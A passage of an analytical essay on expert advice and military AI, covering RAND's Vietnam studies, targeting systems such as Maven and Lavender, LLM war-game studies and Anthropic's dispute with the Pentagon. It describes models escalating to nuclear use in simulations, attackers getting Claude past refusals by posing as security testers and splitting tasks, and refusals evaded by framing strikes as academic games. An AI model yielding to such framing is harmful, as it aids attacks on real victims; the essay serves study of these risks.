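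The report was more careful than this suggests. Gouré and colleagues warned that the interviews were not a statistical sample and couldn't show how the war was going. They also noted that the Viet Cong's organisation was largely intact and that its forces had grown through conscription. The earlier report was cautious too. One reviewer in the roundtable credits Zasloff and Donnell with finding a strong link between American firepower and support for the Viet Cong. But in the written version, Donnell and colleagues only reported some fighters' claim that every dead villager brought in ten recruits, and said the data didn't permit firm conclusions.

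Gouré's evidence about fighters' fear also didn't establish how the bombing affected villagers' loyalties, because bombing can terrify a fighter and still make his neighbours want to join him.

Several colleagues thought Gouré was misreading the interviews. RAND brought in another researcher, Konrad Kellen, to review the evidence. Martini and colleagues describe a memorandum of September 1966 in which Kellen asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that villagers wouldn't join the Viet Cong after being bombed. He also asked whether tactical considerations should be the only criterion for killing people. Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965* includes a recording in which Kellen calls Gouré "extremely partisan". RAND then sent Gus Shubert to Saigon, and he judged Gouré's methods shabby and his conclusions untrustworthy.

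Officials preferred Gouré's version. He regularly briefed Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, in person, and Walt Rostow used his findings in optimistic speeches for President Johnson. Even Westmoreland found Gouré a bit too optimistic. RAND removed him from Vietnam in April 1967, more than two years after he began.

Some later research agrees with part of what Gouré said. *Villager Attitudes During the Final Decade* argues that heavier fighting did not turn villagers against the South Vietnamese government, because they understood that the attacks were aimed at communist soldiers in their hamlets. How villagers reacted therefore remains disputed. But the officials who welcomed Gouré's answer had no good reason in 1965 to think it was better supported than the one they had just rejected.

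RAND handled other studies unevenly as well. In a 1966 paper, David Mozingo anticipated that North Vietnam could launch an offensive in the South. Reviewers at RAND delayed the paper until after the Tet Offensive of 1968, and its release then showed that RAND had known all along that such an attack was possible. In a 1970 study, Stephen Hosmer predicted a bloodbath if the Americans withdrew. RAND colleagues criticised his reasoning, but the Pentagon declassified the study within a month and sent it to the press.

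### Measuring the war by numbers

In a bitter joke told towards the end of the Vietnam War, officials fed all the data on the United States and North Vietnam into a Pentagon computer when President Nixon took office in 1969 and asked when they would win. The answer was that they had won in 1964. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) retells the joke to argue that war involves more than systems analysis can measure.

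The Harvard Crimson's *The Trouble with Vietnam* blames McNamara, who had brought systems analysis to the Pentagon, and complains that improving the numbers became the chief objective of the war. Officers knew their superiors wanted success, so they inflated their counts of enemy dead.

Even honestly reported figures could mislead. The Americans tracked security in the countryside with hamlet surveys. RAND's analysts challenged these surveys and found that heavy firepower had driven peasants into government areas without extending the government's political control. As an invented example, suppose 4,000 of a district's 10,000 people live under government control. Bombing destroys several villages, and 3,000 villagers flee to government camps. The share of people under government control rises from 40% to 70%, although the government has won over nobody and holds no more land.

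Enthoven and his former aide Wayne Smith replied to the critics in their book *How Much Is Enough?*. Enthoven had joined RAND in 1956 (Enthoven, *Oral History Transcript*, 1968), and he ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office during the war. According to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, he and Smith argued that hardly anyone applied systems analysis to the war itself. The office mainly estimated what forces and weapons the military needed. When Enthoven offered informal studies of the fighting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, dismissed them.

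Two of these studies came after the crucial decisions. One found that even if the inflated body counts were accurate, the enemy would still have enough men to fight for years. The other found that North Vietnam was replacing what the bombing destroyed more easily than Washington had expected.

Enthoven and Smith were defending their own record, but they have a good point. A body count is only a measurement. A systems analyst would have compared it with the number of men the enemy could recruit, and then compared attrition with other strategies, including withdrawal. Still, their reply doesn't show that more analysis would have changed the war. McNaughton heard the findings of a serious study before the escalation of 1965, accepted its gloomiest implication and carried on with the war.

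### Why officials used some advice and ignored the rest

Wohlstetter and colleagues told the Air Force how to protect its bombers. Iklé told it how to avoid explosions that could kill Americans and allies and turn the public against nuclear weapons. An official who cared nothing for anyone abroad (*w* = 0 in the factory manager example) would still have had good reason to listen to both.

Vietnamese villagers, who had no say in American policy, suffered most from a mistake about bombing. Officials who cared little about the villagers' losses could treat Gouré's report as useful and Kellen's objections as a nuisance.

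The first interviews also gave officials no option they were willing to take. The Air Force could move its bombers without changing its strategy, but Zasloff and Donnell's findings suggested that the war itself was a mistake. Robert Brigham, one of the historians in the roundtable, points out that the findings gave Johnson no viable alternative to escalation. Johnson could have withdrawn, but he didn't want to. Like Exxon's managers, these officials had heard from their own experts and wanted to continue anyway.

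Learning about the war did change some of the researchers. Edwin Moise, another of the historians, observes that most people at RAND supported the war, and that the dissenters tended to be those who knew most about Vietnam. One of Gouré's co-authors, Anthony Russo, later helped Daniel Ellsberg leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret collection of documents on the war. This supports Stuhlmüller's hope that people act better once they see the consequences. But unlike the officials, who mostly heard briefings, the researchers had read the interviews at length and had no policy of their own to defend.

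RAND changed the research question in both the air-base study and the Vietnam project. In the early 1950s its analysts added a danger that the Air Force's question had left out. In 1965 they switched from asking why people joined the Viet Cong to asking what frightened them, which made it easier to overlook the villagers being bombed. The Air Force sponsored the air-base study. The Pentagon commissioned the Vietnam project, and the Air Force later supplied much of the extra money for RAND's work on the war. Neither client controlled the research tightly, so RAND's staff were free to point out what the military had missed or to tell it what it wanted to hear.

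## Language models in military planning

RAND's analysts studied the bomber bases for about two years before they could brief the Air Force. Officers now expect software to do parts of such work in minutes. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, while a person formally decides. Some now include language models, so an officer can question them in ordinary English.

### From intelligence reports to targets

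*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains what such a system does in a headquarters. The software gathers satellite images, sensor readings, intelligence reports and supply records into one database, then picks out what each user needs. An artillery officer gets a list of likely threats in order of priority, with the units best placed to hit each one. A senior commander might get a warning that the enemy is behaving oddly, with some possible responses. Once a person approves a strike, the system can send the order straight to the guns.

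The best-known example is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). An Army corps first tried the system in 2020, without much success. By 2022 the corps had 20 people doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison doesn't measure whether the 20 chose better targets.

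Maven had about 20,000 users in 2025. A Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Much of the work software takes over is tedious. Planning a day of air strikes officially takes 72 hours, partly because staff at different commands copy target lists between spreadsheets and slides. They also have to match every aircraft with weapons, a crew, a refuelling plane and a radio frequency. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do this scheduling in minutes, much as parcel companies plan deliveries. They don't expect software to reliably choose the right weapon for a target, and would leave that choice to experienced people.

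### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

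Accounts of what the software actually did come mainly from people who won't give their names. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report based on such sources. They said that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately comment, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to. The Pentagon and Palantir later declined to tell reporters how well Maven had performed. So there is official confirmation that AI sped up the planning, but not of how often its suggestions were wrong. (The next section covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude.)

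The speed has not won the war. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mostly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more strikes will bring victory, and he thinks leaders have confused the two. The American command made a similar mistake in Vietnam when it treated enemy dead as a measure of progress.

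The war's outcome suggests that a tool can make an organisation much better at one step of a plan without making the plan any wiser. It doesn't prove that Maven gave bad advice, because nobody knows how the war would have gone without the software. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* offers a reason to expect a tool to help with some steps more than others. Software can predict things governed by physical laws, such as where a shell will land, far better than what people will do. Data on war is scarce, and an enemy's next move is uncertain however much data one has. A general will therefore get a better answer about which buildings he can hit tomorrow than about whether hitting them will make the enemy give up.

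### Fewer mistakes or less checking

In a 2019 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, accepted that AI's faster and broader analysis of information could help commanders obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians. It also warned that the same analysis could lead them to make wrong decisions and launch unlawful attacks, especially while AI remained unpredictable and hard to explain.

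Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a practical example of the hopeful view. Suppose an analyst learns that a building is now a clinic and moves it from the target list to the no-strike list. A planner elsewhere who still has yesterday's spreadsheet may bomb it anyway. A shared database that updates for everyone would prevent this. Without such tools, NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and American aircraft mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

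The worst known case of civilian harm in the Iran war seems to have been a mistake of this kind. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in Minab. More than 165 people died, most of them girls between 7 and 12. People familiar with the inquiry said the military had relied on outdated coordinates. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017.

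This looks like harm done by a less careful actor. The American military gained nothing by hitting a school, and a system that compared old target files with recent pictures could have warned it. But the military already had the most advanced such system anyone had used in war. The published findings don't establish whether Maven or Claude had proposed the school as a target, or whether anyone used either of them to check it. Either way, having the system did not prevent the strike. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Trump administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties. If so, fewer people were responsible for asking the system about civilians.

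Speed makes such questions harder to ask. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day and everyone works a 12-hour shift. A staff of 2,000 can put 24 hours of work into each target, while a staff of 20 can put in about 14 minutes. This exaggerates the loss of time for judgement, because planners prepare many targets before a war and the larger staff would waste much of its time copying data. If the software does the copying and people keep the time they need for judgement, civilians are no worse off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that commanders who see a fast system will cut the time for judgement as well.

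Software that makes strikes more accurate can also increase the number of mistakes if it lets a military strike more often. For example, if it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place, from 2% to 1%, but lets an air force make 500 strikes a day instead of 100, wrong strikes rise from two a day to five.

The people who remain may also check less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers who were taught to double-check everything will assume the system has already done so. They may have little reason to doubt the system, since image-recognition software can report a wrong answer with high confidence and a language model can invent a convincing justification for a bad recommendation.

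CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may rely on such a system, that operators pass an exam before using it for lethal work, and that units record its errors. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires none of this, because it doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software has escaped attention because people assume a human is still making the decision. Cooper's assurance rests on the same assumption. A person who approves a target after a glance makes the final decision but contributes almost nothing to it.

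Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders introduce the systems and supervise their use. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it gives little reassurance about leaders who don't care.

### Lavender and the number of civilians a commander will accept

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine of a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him how the army had used it in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They said Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved Lavender for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to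 make sure it was a man.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one, and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful, and that it doesn't carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

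The two sides disagree less about the software than it seems. A database that combines intelligence and helps analysts find suspects is also a decision-support system, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Lavender as one. The important disagreement is whether analysts really checked the names. Abraham's sources had first-hand experience but were anonymous, while the military was defending its own conduct. Outsiders can't settle the question without the records of individual strikes.

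Abraham's sources also said that the army, not software, decided how many civilians they could kill in a strike. In the first weeks of the war, they said, it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often bombed these men at home with their families, because they were easier to find there. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the attack, but said its forces had continued to obey the law.

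The number of bystander deaths an army accepts should be considered separately from its software's errors. Suppose an army bombs 100 men whom a system has marked as militants, ten of them wrongly, and each bomb also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including the ten wrongly marked men. With perfect software, the army would have made ten fewer strikes and killed 60 fewer civilians. If it had kept the faulty software but waited until only one bystander was near each man, it would have killed 400 fewer.

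| Bystanders killed in each strike | Civilian deaths with ten wrong targets | Civilian deaths with no wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 510 | 450 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 |

Correcting every error saves 60 people here, while the stricter rule saves 400. The rule plays the same part as the factory manager's *w* because it represents how much weight the army gives to other people's lives. A tool that predicts five civilian deaths will not stop a commander whose limit is 20. He might even approve a strike he would have refused had he not known how many people were in the house.

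However, the software also affects how often the army applies the rule. An army that needs days of analysis to find one militant will probably look for important ones. If a system can name thousands of junior militants with almost no effort, the army can apply a permissive rule thousands of times. So Lavender could have contributed to many civilian deaths even if everyone on its list had been a militant.

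### War games with language models

Maven helps with strikes, but a language model could also advise a government on whether to threaten an enemy or back down. Researchers can't test such advice in real crises, so they test models in simulated ones.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern an imaginary country for 14 turns. Every turn, each copy wrote its reasoning privately and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with a peaceful world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each model ten times in each scenario.

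They scored each action for how far it escalated the conflict, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the game. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of its actions, or a little more than once per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and more obedient used them in about 7% of its actions.

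Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained much more about how wars escalate than about how escalation is avoided, but they haven't tested this. All the models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 later models in 2025.

These experiments had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions, and the results for the rest depended on which model played and how the researchers set it up. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they had to simulate a discussion among the players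 or just name the team's actions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, and their simulated discussions contained little real exchange.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, King's College London, 2026) used newer models and longer games. Each game had two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each one. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

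At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

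GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its games against other models. A company that had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safely restrained. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change.

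The rules of the game encouraged aggression. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and a player who gained enough of it won. A player who made a concession would therefore have lost territory. Some instructions also told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. The models may have refused to give way only because refusing helped them win, and they might advise a president differently. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings.

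Later experiments confirm that the set-up matters a great deal. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this study included harsh words and economic pressure, so it was much milder than in Payne's.

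*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one country has nuclear weapons and its enemy can't retaliate. The researchers fixed nine rounds of rising tension, asked nine models to choose only the last move, and varied only the language of the instructions. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine answered once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A military user could presumably get round a refusal the same way.

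### From a player to an adviser

These games show what models do when they make the decisions, but an officer who uses a model as an adviser can reject its recommendations. The officer also knows things that aren't in the instructions, can consult colleagues and lawyers, and will have to live with the result. A model that launches a missile in a game might still give sober advice if asked to list the risks of launching one. Most of the reported military use of Claude involves finding and ranking targets, which the games didn't test.

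A model that plays aggressively could still be dangerous as an adviser. Rivera and colleagues point out that people may come to follow a model's advice with hardly any thought, so that the model decides in practice. If this automation bias is strong in a crisis, the games are better evidence about real decisions than they seem, but they are very weak evidence if officers are mostly sceptical. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same imaginary crisis and randomly assigning them to receive advice from a model, advice from human staff or no advice. They could also vary how aggressive the advice was and measure how far the officers followed it. None of the games above was designed this way. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, had experts and models play separately.

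A crisis could also get worse without any aggressive advice. Leaders buy AI systems to reduce their uncertainty, but they also have to worry about whether the output is accurate. CSET warns that a government may discover that an enemy has tampered with one of its AI systems. The government may then no longer know whether its weapons will work or survive an attack, and if war seems close, it has a reason to strike while it still can.

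The models' sensitivity to wording may matter more to someone who uses them for advice than how aggressive they are on average. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis, or just running the same instructions again, changed the models' decisions. A careful officer could use this to find out how fragile a recommendation is, but one who has already made up his mind could keep asking until he got the answer he wanted. In 1965, officials who disliked RAND's first findings about the Viet Cong had to wait for another researcher to bring them better news, which they could have got from a language model the same afternoon.

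## Whether a tool's maker can choose who uses it

An officer who keeps asking a language model until it recommends what he wants still needs a company to let him use the model. Ought planned to deal with less altruistic users by favouring altruistic ones and monitoring for misuse. This is selective access, a maker's policy of limiting who may use a tool, or for what. A lab with ten staff and a product for academics could easily promise this. A harder test came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for two purposes.

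### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis and simulations.

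Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the department thought it must be free to use any technology it acquires in any lawful way, and would not let private suppliers dictate how it was used.

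The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Unlike Anthropic's executives, an elected government answers to courts, legislators and voters. A commander also needs to know that the software won't reject a command halfway through an operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit when few laws cover a new technology, and the Pentagon writes some of the rules on autonomous weapons.

The military reportedly used Claude in Iran to find and rank targets, which Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover. Anthropic was therefore choosing which uses to allow, while Ought had talked about choosing who could use its tool. A maker can forbid a use in a contract, but it would struggle to specify there how much a general has to care about foreign civilians.

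According to Amodei, the government threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the label implies that Claude is dangerous, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

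On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the supply chain label, which the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and much of its business with defence suppliers. It received the formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the letter as covering only customers' use of Claude directly in their contracts with the department, a narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. He said Anthropic would sue.

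### Two courts

Anthropic brought two cases, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Law the Pentagon had used | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
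| Main reason | Officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them | The restrictions in Claude could block military work |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers but found no evidence that it genuinely feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology.

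Lin also found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to the models installed on national security systems. This helped Anthropic in court, but it is a problem for Ought's idea of monitoring. If a company can't get into a model after a customer installs it, it presumably can't see what officers ask it either. It then has to rely on the contract and on the refusals it trained into the model beforehand, even though national security is where a bad plan could kill the most people.

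The Washington judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions and had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but a company's intentions don't matter under the statute they applied. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work. Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude. On this reasoning, the ability to enforce selective access makes a supplier risky, because a company that can build one refusal into its product can add others.

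Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination, and argued that nobody had done the review the law requires (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warned that AI developers would stop setting safeguards.

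That warning is plausible. A buyer is entitled to reject a product that might refuse to work, and if the Pentagon had only bought a different one, Anthropic would have lost one customer. Under the Washington ruling, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department either, so a maker that refuses loses other customers too. A smaller developer that depends on defence contractors could hardly afford to lose their business.

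### What rivals accepted

OpenAI kept its military work and says it has limits of its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles published in July, in which OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". These limits seem to include everything Anthropic asked for, plus one more restriction.

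The contract allowed more than the principles suggest. The passages that OpenAI released when it signed, at the end of February, allowed use for all lawful purposes, except directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the rules in force at signing would continue to apply even if the government later loosened them. Still, the limits in these passages come from the government's own rules, which is close to what the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, according to press reports that month.

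The Pentagon could replace Claude because other suppliers were available. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were rushing to move classified work to other companies' models and had begun deploying versions adapted for the military. Meanwhile, the military had kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

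On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than Anthropic's two exceptions, so the two sides still disagreed publicly about the subject of their dispute.

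The government had asked the appeals court two days earlier not to rehear the case (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December, Anthropic had one judgment in its favour and another against it, and the Pentagon was still treating it as a risk.

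Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, more than 400 times the value of the disputed contract, so it can afford to refuse a customer. But the refusal seems to have done little to limit the Pentagon, because it had other models it could use. The refusal may have influenced the terms other companies asked for, though nothing they have published settles whether it did.

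### Catching misuse

Ought's second safeguard was monitoring, which OpenAI and Anthropic now do on a larger scale than Ought ever did. Both publish reports on users they have banned. Most cases involve fraud, hacking or propaganda, but in some the user wanted help with planning and judgement.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and threatened to publish the data. Claude helped him break in and decide which data to take, and it examined the victims' finances to help him decide how much money to demand. Anthropic banned his accounts when it discovered the operation, but he had already stolen his victims' data and threatened them.

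In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude would normally have refused, but the attackers told it they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Ought's approach of splitting reasoning into small steps makes each answer easier to verify, but it also makes it easier for users to hide their purpose unless somebody looks at all the steps together. Neither a person nor a model can tell what the whole inquiry is for from a single step, such as checking whether a paragraph mentions a placebo.

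OpenAI's October 2025 report describes users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Some asked ChatGPT to help draft proposals for monitoring social media, and one wanted a plan for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that the Chinese state persecutes. OpenAI banned the accounts. Help with a proposal may let an official get a surveillance system sooner by speeding up approval, even though it doesn't produce the system itself.

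The closest evidence on whether refusal stops users is a case in OpenAI's February 2026 report. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT planning it.

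All these cases come from the companies' own accounts, and the companies can describe only the misuse they detected. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. That is a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and we can't tell from the reports whether serious misuse is rare or mostly goes unnoticed. The reports probably overrepresent clumsy users, such as an official who asks for help with his progress reports. We also rarely learn what banned users did next, because a company can't see who uses its competitors' products.

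Rare misuse is hard to catch without bothering many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a tool's million users are planning serious harm, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations, which is expensive and intrudes on privacy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, hope that AI systems could report how people use advanced models without exposing individual users. That might make monitoring cheaper and more acceptable, though someone would still have to decide what counts as misuse.

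The largest gap in Ought's answer is how to define misuse. The people in the threat reports are mostly criminals and spies, whose plans break some country's law or the company's own rules. The 2022 commenter was thinking of ordinary companies, armies and government departments. The factory manager who asks for the cheapest legal solvent breaks no rule, and neither does a landlord who wants a higher rent. Even a perfect monitoring team would leave both alone. To stop them, a maker would have to judge its customers' lawful business, and most of those customers would soon find another supplier.

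### Models that anyone can download

Users who are refused can also turn to open-weight models. The maker of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Users don't need an account, and they can retrain their copies to refuse less. The maker can't see what they ask or take back the copies they have downloaded.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests against the Chinese government. The tool itself appeared to run on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, so OpenAI could stop helping with the code but could not switch off the tool.

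How much selective access achieves therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The gap may have changed during 2026, and an average over general tests can hide a larger gap in one skill, such as finding weaknesses in software. But if the gap is close to three months, a company that refuses a user delays his access to a comparable tool by about that long.

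The delay also affects people unequally. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which a government or large company can buy, but a lone criminal may have to use a smaller, weaker model. Selective access is therefore least effective against the rich organisations that worried the commenter most.

Restricting access for a few months can still be worthwhile if somebody uses the time. Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, because attackers could exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. On 1 December 2026 the company announced that Mythos 5.2 would be available on Amazon's cloud service for the American government. Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions can use it, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).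 A tool's maker can check who applicants are and what they do much more easily than it can check how altruistic they are.

Some of the organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed, and it expects checking and repairing them to become the bottleneck. If comparable open-weight models are released before the flaws are fixed, the restriction will have done little to protect the defenders, even though they found many flaws.

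This is a better case for selective access than the Pentagon's use of Claude, because a defender who gets the tool first can repair the flaw and make the advantage permanent. Early access to a general planning tool gives no similar lasting advantage. If careful companies get it three months before careless or selfish ones, they may make better decisions during those months, but the neighbours' wells will be no safer once the other companies have it too.

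### Giving the tools to everyone

If makers can't keep selfish users out for long, they could try to make sure everyone else has the tools too. Lukas Finnveden argued for this in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thought it would probably be great if AI systems that help people understand and predict the world became widely available quickly. If these systems are powerful enough, it might be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them.

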